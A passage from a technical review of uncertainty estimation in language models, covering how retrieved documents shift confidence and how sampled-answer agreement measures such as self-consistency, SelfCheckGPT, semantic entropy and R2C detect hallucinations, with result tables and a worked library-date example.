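| Mistral, PopQA | 1.51 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Mistral, Natural Questions | 1.98 | 1.28 | 1.40 | 1.32 |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 0.96 | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.74 |

By the formula above, Llama 2's typical answer probability on PopQA was 0.28 with no document (entropy 1.29), 0.33 with a random document (1.11) and 0.71 with the right one (0.34). The right document made the model much surer, but the random one also made it somewhat surer without making it more accurate. With an irrelevant document, all seven measures fell significantly on PopQA for both models. On Natural Questions, Mistral's predictive entropy was even lower with an irrelevant document than with the right one.

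On TriviaQA, however, irrelevant documents raised predictive entropy for both models, although the three text-only measures still fell. Only the prompt with a document included an instruction to answer in at most ten tokens, and shorter answers leave less room for variation. This could explain part of the fall when an irrelevant document was added, but it does not affect comparisons between irrelevant and right documents.

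Agreement among answers can also be misleading. On PopQA, the number of distinct meanings in Mistral's answers fell from 4.18 to 1.08 with an irrelevant document, the same figure as with the right one. A model would produce this pattern if it replied every time that the document did not contain the answer. A system that treated agreement as confidence would then count those refusals as confident answers.

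In many of the tests with documents, the measures also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, except when the document was the right one.

### Five conditions for a sound measure

Soudani and colleagues set out five conditions on how uncertainty should change when a model receives a document. Most of their examples use the question of what Manchester United's stadium is called (Old Trafford). The last column of the table shows how often semantic entropy moved in the required direction when Llama 2 answered Natural Questions given the right document.

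| What happens to the answer | Example | Uncertainty should | Semantic entropy did so |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays the same, and the document supports it | "Old Trafford" both times | Fall | 79% |
| It stays the same, and the document contradicts it | "Wembley Stadium" both times | Rise | 32% |
| It changes from a contradicted answer to a supported one | "Wembley Stadium" becomes "Old Trafford" | Fall | 93% |
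| It changes from a supported answer to a contradicted one | "Old Trafford" becomes "Wembley Stadium" | Rise | 45% |
| It stays the same, and the document is unrelated | The model names the same author of *The Origin of Species* with and without the document | Stay about the same | – |

Existing measures of uncertainty tend to fall whenever a document is added, so they mostly meet the two conditions that require uncertainty to fall and mostly violate the two that require it to rise. For example, when Llama 2 kept a wrong answer despite having the right document, the count of distinct meanings rose in only 5% of cases. Measures do sometimes rise when they should. On TriviaQA, Llama 2's predictive entropy rose from 0.95 to 1.33 when BM25's documents led the model from a right answer to a wrong one.

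No measure consistently met the condition for unrelated documents either. On PopQA, when Llama 2's answer stayed the same, average predictive entropy barely changed, from 0.90 to 0.91. Since the average over all PopQA questions fell from 1.29 to 1.11, the fall must have come from questions on which the model, given an unrelated document, switched to an answer in which it was, on average, more confident.

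The conditions assume that the document is true and does not contradict itself, which a live system cannot guarantee. If the town history misprinted the date, the conditions would still require the model to become more confident in the wrong date. In the main tests, Soudani and colleagues used the reference answer to decide whether a document supported or contradicted the model's answer. This works when they supply the right document but is less reliable with search results, because a document may be irrelevant to a wrong answer rather than contradict it. A second version, which compared the answers directly with the documents, gave similar results.

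The choice of models also limits the study. Both have about seven billion parameters, and one of them, Llama 2, dates from 2023. Soudani and colleagues chose them because the papers that introduced the uncertainty measures used them. They also propose a formula that adjusts uncertainty based on how well the document supports the answer.

### Medical questions and differences between models

Other models react to documents in quite different ways. In *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024), Ozaki, Kato and colleagues tested nine models on 2,206 medical exam questions with four options each. They took the probability of the model's preferred option as its confidence. Each question came with no document, with an explanation that supported the correct answer, or with three explanations from unrelated questions. (They also tried mixing the correct explanation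 with two unrelated ones.)

The table shows results for three of the models, with documents placed before the question. Average confidence combines the paper's separate figures for right and wrong answers. Calibration error here is a variant of ECE that avoids bins with very few answers.

| Model | Documents | Average confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 (3.8B) | None | 0.57 | 51.5% | 0.056 |
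| | Correct explanation | 0.96 | 86.1% | 0.098 |
| | Three irrelevant | 0.85 | 51.8% | 0.337 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | None | 0.63 | 60.5% | 0.040 |
| | Correct explanation | 0.81 | 90.0% | 0.094 |
| | Three irrelevant | 0.66 | 45.7% | 0.204 |
| Llama 2 70B | None | 0.40 | 38.3% | 0.022 |
| | Correct explanation | 0.50 | 72.6% | 0.224 |
| | Three irrelevant | 0.39 | 32.1% | 0.072 |

Phi-3.5 is the clearest case of a model becoming more confident without becoming more accurate. Irrelevant documents left its accuracy at about 52% but raised its average confidence from 0.57 to 0.85. Qwen2.5 72B's confidence rose only slightly, but its accuracy fell by 15 percentage points, so its confidence was also far too high. The correct explanation nearly doubled Llama 2 70B's accuracy but raised its confidence by only 0.10, which left it badly underconfident.

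Ozaki and colleagues conclude that irrelevant documents rarely raise confidence. This holds for most of the nine models but not for Phi-3.5, which they single out, along with Qwen, for recognising relevant documents. The multiple-choice format probably also affected some results. For example, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy dropped from 59.0% to 20.9% when it received the correct explanation, which is hard to attribute to the document's content. The same correction would not work for all models, since Phi-3.5 needs its confidence lowered after retrieval and Llama 2 70B often needs it raised.

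### Stated confidence with noisy passages

Many commercial services do not reveal token probabilities, so users can only ask the model how sure it is. Liu and colleagues studied this stated confidence in four models with seven or eight billion parameters, one each from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families and two from DeepSeek's reasoning models. When given three passages from an ordinary Wikipedia search, the models had average ECEs of 0.41 to 0.58 across four question sets.

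To find out why, the researchers gave two of the models a passage containing the correct answer, either alone or with two passages that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written to be unhelpful. These supported a false answer, covered a related topic or had nothing to do with the question. Passages supporting a false answer harmed calibration most. Average confidence stayed about as high as with the correct passage alone, although the evidence conflicted and the models made more mistakes. Related and irrelevant passages raised average confidence. Irrelevant passages also harmed the models' ability to rank right answers above wrong ones more than related passages did.

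From these results, Liu and colleagues derived three rules for a model with retrieved passages:

- If some passages support a false answer, it should give the answer and confidence that it would have given without any passages.
- Irrelevant passages should not change its answer or confidence.
- If no passage is helpful, it should rely on what it learned in training.

Soudani and colleagues' conditions assume that documents are true, but these rules do not. However, if the town history gives 1921 and an old guidebook gives 1912, the first rule has the model fall back on its training and keep its original answer of 1911 and its original confidence. Looking for a third source would be more useful. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may lower confidence in conflicting cases without correcting the answer.

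Their training method, NOVA, teaches a model to follow the rules. For each training question, the model writes several responses in which it judges each passage, judges the passages as a group, answers, and states its confidence. The researchers discard responses that misjudge the passages or ignore the rules, then keep the one whose confidence best matches the outcome, meaning close to 100% for a right answer and close to 0% for a wrong one. About 2,000 of these examples are enough to train the model.

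NOVA lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average ECE from 0.411 to 0.266 and raised its AUROC from 0.605 to 0.751. For Qwen2.5 7B, ECE fell from 0.366 to 0.264 and AUROC rose from 0.730 to 0.768. The written judgments seem to matter, because training Llama on the same answers and confidence figures without the judgments only lowered its ECE to 0.353. Putting the rules in the prompt, which requires no training, lowered it to 0.314.

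These are substantial gains, but all four models still had an unsatisfactory average ECE of more than 0.25. The gains carried over from the prepared passages to real search results. With one search method, Llama's ECE fell from 0.472 to 0.193. Liu and colleagues tested only small models, so it is unknown whether larger ones need this training.

A system can also probe a model's confidence without training the model. In *When to Trust*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) do this using facts from a knowledge graph, a database of entities and the relations between them. They ask the question once normally, then twice more while telling the model to assume its previous answer was wrong, once because the evidence was poor and once because the model used the evidence poorly. An answer that appears in all three replies gets a higher score than one that appears once. Ren and colleagues report better calibration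 on two question sets. However, telling a model it was wrong may push it to abandon a correct answer.

### Predicting correctness from the passages

Another approach ignores the model's confidence and estimates how useful its passages are. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, define usefulness relative to a particular model. They give the model one passage $p$ at a time with a question $x$ and record its answer. The passage's usefulness is

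$$v(x, p) = \frac{a + e}{2}$$

where $a$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $e$ is a number from 0 to 1 for how well the passage supports the answer. In one example, the question is who sings a certain duet with Reba McEntire. Gemma 2 9B answers correctly with a passage that names Linda Davis, but passages about McEntire's other duets lead it to name the wrong singers.

Computing $v$ requires knowing the right answer, so Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata train a small network to predict $v$ from the question and passage alone. They train it mostly to put pairs of passages in the right order. For a new question, the system scores each of the five retrieved passages and uses the highest score as its confidence, on the reasoning that one good passage is often enough.

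The table compares AUROC for this method and three others when Llama 3.1 8B answered questions from six datasets. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to the word "True" when asked whether its answer is right.

| Confidence score | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions | SQuAD | PopQA | RefuNQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised score | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
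| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Passage usefulness | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

Passage usefulness helped most on RefuNQ, which includes questions about things that do not exist. A model can answer such a question confidently and then rate its own answer as true, but the passages still look useless. P(True) was clearly better on TriviaQA, perhaps because Llama could answer many of the questions without the passages. It also took far more computation because it used ten sampled answers and 20 worked examples in the prompt.

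The scores were also useful for deciding when to abstain. Gemma 2 27B answered 65% of questions correctly on average across the six sets. When it answered only the 80% with the highest usefulness scores, its accuracy rose to 74%.

Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata trained a separate predictor for each model and question set, so their method needs many labelled questions. Taking the highest score may also work poorly when the answer requires combining two passages. The predictor never processes the final answer, so if the model misreads the town history and answers 1919, that answer gets the same confidence as 1921 would have.

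### Tracing a token's probability to its source

A system with access to a model's internal computations can estimate how much of each token's probability came from the retrieved documents. *TPA* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) divides that probability among seven sources. The two most relevant here are the retrieved documents and the model's feed-forward networks, where researchers believe much of its knowledge from training is stored.

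A language model processes text in layers. In each layer, an attention block brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes the result. Both add their output to a running list of numbers, the hidden state, from which the model eventually computes its token probabilities. TPA computes the probability of the chosen token from the hidden state before and after each addition, and counts the difference as the contribution of that part. For a token $y$ and a model with $L$ layers, the contributions add up exactly to the final probability:

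$$P(y) = \Delta_{\text{start}} + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big(\Delta^{(l)}_{\text{attention}} + \Delta^{(l)}_{\text{feed-forward}}\Big) + \Delta_{\text{norm}}$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{start}}$ is the probability before the first layer and $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ is the effect of a final rescaling step. TPA then approximately divides the attention contribution among the question, the documents, the answer so far and the current token, mainly according to how much attention each receives.

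Suppose the token "21" in "1921" has a probability of 0.90, of which attention contributes 0.60 and the feed-forward networks 0.22. If 80% of the attention went to the town history, TPA would attribute 0.48 to the documents. If the documents had contributed almost nothing, the date would probably have come from training, even if the answer presented it as a quotation from the town history.

Documents contribute little to the prediction of words such as "the" and "of", so a low contribution from the documents matters only for some words. Lu and colleagues therefore average the seven contributions separately for nouns, numbers, verbs and other parts of speech. A classifier trained on labelled responses then uses these averages to predict whether a response contains a hallucination, which here means content inconsistent with the documents.

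On RAGTruth, a collection of labelled responses based on supplied documents, TPA's AUROC was 0.787 for Llama 2 7B, 0.821 for Llama 3 8B and 0.910 for Mistral 7B. For the newer Qwen3 8B, it was 0.824, compared with 0.792 for the better of two rival methods. Another language model labelled the Qwen3 responses, and in a check it had agreed with human labels 82% of the time.

The warning signs differ between models, so each model needs its own classifier. For example, a large contribution from the final rescaling step to numbers was a sign of hallucination in Llama 2 7B but of accuracy in Llama 2 13B. Extracting the contributions took about 20 seconds per response and requires access that commercial services rarely provide. TPA assumes that the documents are relevant and correct, so it can only show that an answer departs from them.

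### A practical test

Developers can test their own system by running the same labelled questions with no passage, with a relevant passage and with an irrelevant one, and recording accuracy, average confidence and AUROC for each run. The instructions and length limit should be identical in all three runs to avoid the confound in Soudani and colleagues' prompts.

If irrelevant passages raise confidence but not accuracy, as they did for Phi-3.5, some of the confidence comes merely from the extra text in the input. A recalibration map fitted on answers without passages would then be wrong for answers with them. Developers should fit a new map on answers produced with real search results, including failed searches, and repeat the check if the system retrieves in several rounds. Adding false passages to the test would show whether confidence falls when sources conflict.

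The same comparison can help with a single important question if the system can compute the probability of one fixed answer under each input. Suppose the model gives 1921 a probability of 0.05 with no passage, 0.06 with a passage about canal locks and 0.96 with the town history. Nearly all of the increase then comes from the content of the town history. But the comparison cannot show that a passage is true or about the right library.

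## Sampling several answers and measuring their agreement

Suppose a program asks the model ten times when the Harrow Vale library opened, without giving it any documents. The model answers 1911 six times, 1921 three times and 1912 once. A single answer of 1911 had a raw confidence of 0.82, which did not show that the model would often give another date. An agreement score measures how consistent several sampled answers to the same question are.

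### Why known facts repeat and guesses scatter

The program draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so answers vary only where the model spreads its probability over several tokens. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) gives the example of a text that begins "Lionel Messi is a". The model has probably read about Messi many times, so it gives "footballer" a high probability. If the text begins "John Smith is a", many occupations are about equally likely, and repeated samples will name different ones.

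The chance that two samples give the same answer is the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible answers. If the model gives one year a probability of 0.95, two samples agree at least 90% of the time. If it spreads its probability evenly over ten years, they agree only 10% of the time.

*Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) treats incompatible answers to one question as a sign that the model has no stable belief about it. A common explanation for why the model answers anyway is that its training rewarded fluent answers more than well-judged abstention. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) call an answer a "confabulation" if it is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change it. Agreement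 scores are designed to catch these errors, but are much less useful against a mistake that the model makes every time.

The scatter also depends on the sampling temperature, the constant $T$ that divides the logits before the softmax. Suppose that after "19" the model gives "11", "21" and "12" probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At a temperature of 0.5 these become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so the same model would show much higher agreement on 1911. Agreement scores are therefore comparable only at the same temperature. The studies described here used temperatures from 0.4 to 1.0.

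### Taking a majority vote

Agreement can be used to choose an answer as well as to judge one. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, have the model solve a problem step by step several times, ignore the reasoning, and take the most common final answer. For $m$ sampled answers $a_1, \dots, a_m$, the chosen answer is

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

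where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. The method relies on the idea that a problem often has several valid routes to its one right answer, whereas faulty reasoning tends to end in different places. In one example, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far apart the stops are. When PaLM 540B wrote the most probable solution, it overlooked the second stop and answered 40. Two sampled solutions reached the right answer of 25 by different routes. One subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20.

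With 40 samples per question, voting raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. Accuracy rose less on the factual questions of HotpotQA, from 28.9% to 33.8%, perhaps because reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned. Wang and colleagues also found that accuracy on GSM8K was higher where more samples agreed, so the winning answer's share of the vote can serve as a confidence score. Weighting each vote by its length-normalised probability made almost no difference to accuracy.

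In the library example, the vote returns the wrong answer, 1911, but confidence in it falls from 0.82 to 0.60. Some of that drop could be luck. If the model had an 82% chance of answering 1911 each time, six or fewer of ten samples would give that answer about 9% of the time.

### Checking each sentence against other samples

A vote needs short answers that a program can match. For longer text, Manakul and colleagues compare each sentence of a response with other responses to the same prompt. The model writes a main response at a temperature of 0, which removes the randomness, and then $N$ more at a temperature of 1. A checker decides whether each sample $n$ supports sentence $i$, and the sentence's score is the average of the results:

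$$S(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} x_i^n$$

Here $x_i^n$ is 0 if the sample supports the sentence, 1 if it does not, and 0.5 if the checker gives no clear answer. A higher score means the sentence is more likely to be a hallucination. The sentence "The library opened in 1911" would score 0.4 against the ten library samples, because four of them give another year.

SelfCheckGPT has five variants that compare the texts differently. The one described above prompts a language model to judge whether the sample supports the sentence. Another uses an entailment model, a smaller network trained to detect whether one text implies or contradicts another. Entailment models can also check claims against sources. The variant that needs the least computation counts words across all the samples and scores each sentence by its rarest word. *SelfCheck-Eval*, from 2026, extends this variant by counting close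 synonyms together. Of the remaining two, one measures how similar the sentences are, and the other generates multiple-choice questions and compares the answers.

To test them, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and drew 20 further samples for each. Annotators labelled all 1,908 sentences in the main passages and found 27% of them accurate. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect detector scores 100, and a random one scores the percentage of sentences that are of the kind being sought. The last column gives the correlation between the passages' average scores and human ratings, where 1 is perfect.

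| Score | Finding inaccurate sentences | Finding accurate sentences | Correlation for whole passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 73.0 | 27.0 | – |
| Average token log-probability | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.57 |
| Lowest token probability | 87.5 | 50.5 | 0.58 |
| SelfCheckGPT, rarest word | 85.6 | 58.5 | 0.65 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment model | 92.5 | 66.1 | 0.74 |
| SelfCheckGPT, language model | 93.4 | 67.1 | 0.78 |

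The two best variants clearly beat GPT-3's own token probabilities, although they used only the text it generated. The figures for inaccurate sentences look high partly because such sentences were common. The samples were a good substitute for a source on this test, but the language-model variant's correlation rose from 0.78 to 0.86 when the researchers replaced the samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article.

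### Semantic entropy

Sampled answers often differ in wording but not in meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced semantic entropy to measure only the differences in meaning. It takes three steps:

1. The model samples several answers to the question.
2. An entailment model compares the answers in pairs, with the question attached to each. Two answers go into the same group if each entails the other. "1911" and "It opened in 1911" belong together because the question supplies what the shorter answer leaves out.
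3. The program adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group $c$ and computes the entropy over groups.

$$\text{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\ln p(c \mid x)$$

In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, the answers "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London" have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Merging the first two lowers the entropy from 0.94 to 0.33.

If a service does not reveal token probabilities, each group's share of the samples can stand in for its probability. Farquhar and colleagues found that this discrete version works about as well. For the library it gives

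$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.90 \text{ nats}$$

A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithms are natural. With ten samples, entropy ranges from 0 nats, when all the answers mean the same thing, to 2.30, when they all differ in meaning.

The grouping step makes some mistakes. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generated answers by hand and found the entailment model right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA, a set of questions about supplied passages. Requiring two answers to entail each other can also be too strict. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about when a television company launched its digital service. Some sampled answers gave 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year but the year does not entail the full date, so the method put them in separate groups and wrongly reported uncertainty.

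The 2023 experiments used OPT models with up to 30 billion parameters, and semantic entropy predicted their accuracy better than the alternatives did. The 2024 study drew ten samples per question from six models in the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, on five sets of questions covering trivia, general knowledge, biology and mathematics. Over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for ordinary entropy and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal state.

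Paragraph-length answers need more preparation before they can be compared, because two samples may cover different facts without disagreeing. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split the text into 150 claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the researchers computed the entropy over those answers and the original claim. These scores detected false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true.

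### Which measure of agreement to use

Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, compared three ways of turning a set of answers into a confidence score between 0 and 1. Agreement is the share of samples that give the most common answer. First-second distance is that share minus the share of the runner-up. The third measure starts from the entropy of the answers, divides it by the highest value possible for that number of distinct answers $k$, and subtracts the result from 1:

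$$\text{Ent} = 1 - \frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \ln p_i}{\ln k}$$

The table shows them applied to the library samples and to two other patterns where the leading answer also has six of the ten votes.

| Votes | Agreement | First-second distance | Entropy-based confidence | Discrete semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 3, 1 (the library) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| 6, 4 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
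| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 1.23 |

Agreement is the same for all three patterns. First-second distance and entropy-based confidence are lowest for the 6–4 split, where the second answer has four of the ten samples. Under semantic entropy, the same split is the most certain of the three, because its samples contain only two meanings. Switching between these measures can therefore change which answers a system rates as reliable, even when the samples are identical.

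Lyu and colleagues tested eleven models on nine sets of reasoning questions, sampling 40 answers per question. The table gives Brier scores for some of the models, where lower is better. The last column shows the best score from a method that did not use agreement. That method was stated confidence for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, P(True) for Codex, and the length-normalised score for the others.

| Model | Agreement | First-second distance | Entropy-based confidence | Best other method |
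|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.119 | 0.114 | 0.116 | 0.154 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.221 | 0.207 | 0.205 | 0.271 |
| Codex | 0.151 | 0.159 | 0.175 | 0.179 |
| Llama 70B | 0.154 | 0.165 | 0.182 | 0.252 |
| Olmo 7B, after preference training | 0.268 | 0.259 | 0.253 | 0.523 |

Using any of the three measures mattered more than choosing the best one. Lyu and colleagues recommend first-second distance or the entropy-based measure for models with preference training, and simple agreement for other models. The advice for preference-trained models rests on few cases, and only one pair of models isolated the effect of that training. On Olmo, all three measures had slightly worse Brier scores than the 0.25 that a system would get by assigning a confidence of 0.5 to every answer.

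Asking for an explanation before the answer improved the Brier scores of the larger models. This does not necessarily contradict Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that step-by-step reasoning worsened calibration on mathematics, because the Brier score also tends to improve when a model gets more answers right.

### What later comparisons found

*Decoding Memories* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT with Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on four sets of questions. Semantic entropy still did well, with AUROCs from 0.77 to 0.86. SelfCheckGPT's ranged from 0.61 to 0.75, much weaker than its original tests would suggest, but those tests used passages about people, while here the models wrote one-sentence answers.

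Semantic entropy performed poorly when models could search. Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning*, tested systems that alternate between reasoning and retrieval, using 500 questions each from PopQA, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. In five such systems with Qwen2.5 7B supplying the answers, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of only 0.575, compared with 0.743 for the share of samples matching the system's main answer and 0.679 for the number of distinct meanings. Soudani and colleagues attribute the poor results of semantic entropy and similar measures to their reliance on token probabilities. For a system that retrieves documents, counting answers seems safer than weighting them by probability.

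### Varying the search as well as the answer

Samples that draw on the same misleading passage tend to give the same wrong answer. To find out whether an answer depends on one passage, the system has to change the passages it gives the model.

R2C, the method that Soudani and colleagues propose, does this by disturbing the search. The system first answers the question normally and records each step of its reasoning along with the search query it wrote. It then makes ten more attempts. For each one, it randomly chooses one of three changes:

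- **Rephrase the query:** The system keeps the reasoning up to a randomly chosen step but words the search differently, which may bring up other documents.
- **Rethink the evidence:** At a randomly chosen step, the model treats the information found so far as unhelpful or misleading and writes a new query on that basis.
- **Check the answer:** At the end, the model summarises the documents and judges whether they support the answer and whether the answer fits the question. If not, it resumes the search.

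After the change, the system continues as usual until it reaches an answer. Confidence in the original answer is the share of new attempts that match it.

The table shows the average number of different documents that R2C and three simpler methods retrieved per question while producing the extra answers.

| What varies between attempts | Documents | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The final step only, with the same documents | 5.8 | 0.706 |
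| The whole attempt, restarted from the question | 15.4 | 0.743 |
| Everything after a randomly chosen step | 16.4 | 0.765 |
| R2C's three changes | 24.7 | 0.820 |

Methods that brought in more documents were better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This fits the idea that a sound answer should stay the same when the evidence changes, although R2C's extra checks may also explain part of its lead. No single change was best in every case. Rephrasing alone did slightly better than the full mixture in one test on HotpotQA, and checking the answer worked best for one of the systems. With GPT-4o mini in place of Qwen, R2C averaged 0.835 and restarting from the question averaged 0.727.

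R2C's scores can also help choose between systems. Soudani and colleagues collected all five systems' answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and added up the confidence scores in each group. Choosing the group with the highest total gave 39.9% correct answers, compared with 33.0% for the best single system. Perfect selection would have given 47.4%.

Sun, Liu and Shao (2026), in *CQC-RAG*, cite earlier work in which rewording a query without changing its meaning made retrieval 15% to 20% worse on average. Their system searches only once, for a single pool of documents, and a language model writes four paraphrases of the question, keeping all names unchanged. A reranker then sorts the pool separately for the original question and each paraphrase, so the model reads a different selection each time. For each version of the question, the model must copy out a passage that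 answers it and then answer from that passage alone.

This produces up to five different answers. A second language model takes each answer with its quoted passage and judges it against all five versions of the question, giving a probability of "Yes" each time. With $\mu$ the average of those five probabilities and $\text{Var}$ their variance, the answer's score is

$$S = \mu - 0.5\,\mu \cdot \text{Var}$$

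and the system returns the answer with the highest score. The second term penalises answers that look good under only some wordings. Suppose one answer gets 0.9 for all five versions and another gets 1.0 for four of them and 0.5 for the last. Both average 0.9, but the second has a variance of 0.04 and scores 0.882. The penalty is always small. For probabilities between 0 and 1 it cannot reach even 0.1, so the average does most of the work.

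CQC-RAG answered 59.7% of TriviaQA questions and 32.6% of MuSiQue questions correctly, compared with 49.2% and 12.3% for the same model, Qwen3 8B, with ordinary retrieval. The paraphrases contributed little to the improvement. When Sun and colleagues sampled several answers to the original question instead, accuracy fell by only 0.5 percentage points on TriviaQA and 0.4 on MuSiQue. It fell by 15.9 and 8.6 points when they let the model answer without first quoting a passage.

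CQC-RAG's scoring step improved accuracy moderately. Given the same candidate answers, it got 60.4% right on TriviaQA, compared with 58.2% for a majority vote. On MuSiQue, it got 32.9% right, compared with 27.0%. CQC-RAG's main advantage over plain resampling is therefore that it ties each answer to a quotation and has another model judge the pair. Sun and colleagues tested whether the score picks the best answer to a question, whereas R2C's AUROC results measure how well a score separates the questions a system gets right from those it gets wrong.

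### When a model repeats the same mistake

Agreement is evidence of truth only if wrong answers tend to differ between samples, but some errors recur. Farquhar and colleagues list several kinds of recurring error, including misconceptions learned from training text and systematic failures of reasoning. If the training text included a popular but mistaken web page about Harrow Vale, all ten samples might give 1911. Agreement would then be 1 and semantic entropy 0, and the check would increase the system's confidence in the wrong answer.

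How often this happens depends on the model and the questions, but AUROC sets an upper limit. A wrong answer on which all samples agree has the highest possible confidence, so a right answer can at best tie with it, and a tie counts as half. If a share $r$ of wrong answers are unanimous, then

$$\text{AUROC} \le 1 - \frac{r}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r \le 2\,(1 - \text{AUROC}).$$

In the 2026 retrieval tests, restarting from the question had an average AUROC of 0.743, so on average at most 51% of the wrong answers can have been unanimous. For R2C, which scored 0.820, the limit is 36%. In the 2024 study of semantic entropy, it is about 42%, assuming the discrete version also scored 0.790. The true shares may be far lower, because disagreement over right answers also reduces AUROC, but these limits still allow for many repeated errors.

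More often, a wrong answer is the most common one without being unanimous. Even with 40 samples per question, PaLM's most common answer was wrong on 25.6% of GSM8K problems.

Newer models may repeat the same wrong answer more often when resampled. In Chauhan and colleagues' tests on SimpleQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence seemed almost as high for wrong answers as for right ones. If a model gives a wrong date a probability near 1, resampling that step will nearly always return the same date. Resampling the whole response might still help if the model reasons before answering, since new reasoning could lead to a different date.

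Changing the retrieved documents is the best-supported way to expose repeated errors in a retrieval system. In the R2C tests, regenerating the final step from the same documents gave the lowest average AUROC of the four methods, and the method that found the most documents gave the highest. There were exceptions, such as one system on MuSiQue, where keeping the documents fixed gave an AUROC of 0.813, against 0.758 for R2C. Paraphrasing the question takes less computation but seems to help less, since CQC-RAG performed only slightly worse without it.

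These variations are unlikely to expose an error that the model learned in training and that the available documents repeat. If both the model and every page in the index give 1911, rephrasing the question or having the model reason through it again will still produce 1911. Finding that error requires an independent source, such as the library's own records.

### The cost of sampling

Each extra answer takes about as much computation as the first, and Gao and colleagues estimate that these methods usually take 5 to 10 times as much as a single answer. Comparing the answers adds relatively little. Ten answers make 45 pairs, but Kuhn and colleagues compare each new answer with only one member of each existing group, using an entailment model much smaller than the model that writes the answers.

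The first few samples help most. Lyu and colleagues found that three to five samples gave much better confidence estimates than one, and that the gains usually levelled off after 15 to 20. Wang and colleagues suggest starting with five or ten samples for voting. For SelfCheckGPT, going from 4 samples to 20 raised the correlation with human ratings only from 0.76 to 0.78.

Extra samples bring diminishing returns because quadrupling their number only halves the sampling error. If the model's true rate of answering 1911 is 0.6, the share of 1911 answers in a set of $n$ samples has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4 / n}$, which is 0.15 for ten samples and 0.08 for 40. Small sets can also miss disagreement. A model that gives one answer 80% of the time will give it in all ten samples about 11% of the time.

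Fewer samples are needed when they are more varied. R2C reached an average AUROC of about 0.77 with three extra attempts and about 700 generated tokens. Restarting from the question or from a random step took ten attempts and about 1,700 tokens to do roughly as well. The attempts are independent, so a system with enough hardware can run them at the same time, and the user waits for little more than one additional answer.

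Gao and colleagues' Decoding Memory Pipeline reduces the computation needed for each sampled answer. Sampled answers often begin with the same words, such as "The capital of Brazil is". With Llama 2 7B, more than 70% of pairs of answers shared an opening. The pipeline stores the probabilities the model computed for earlier answers and reuses them, without running the model again, as long as a new answer matches the beginning of a stored one.

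This reuse leaves the sampling probabilities unchanged. Two further steps save more computation by making the samples less random. The program lowers the temperature for tokens that seem to add little to the answer, and it reuses a stored token outright if the token was the model's first choice with a probability above 0.8. On one set of questions, reuse alone skipped 57% of the model's token computations, and all three steps skipped 67%.

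Across two models and four sets of questions, the full pipeline made sampling 1.9 to 2.8 times faster. The average AUROC of seven detection methods changed by between −0.5 and +1.3 percentage points, but individual results varied more. For example, SelfCheckGPT's AUROC fell by 5 points with Mistral on SQuAD, a set of questions based on Wikipedia. If ten answers normally take ten times as long as one, the largest speedup would cut that to about three and a half times. Models that reason at length would probably gain less from simple reuse, because their samples are likely to diverge early and share no text after that.

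## Having the model judge and revise its own answer

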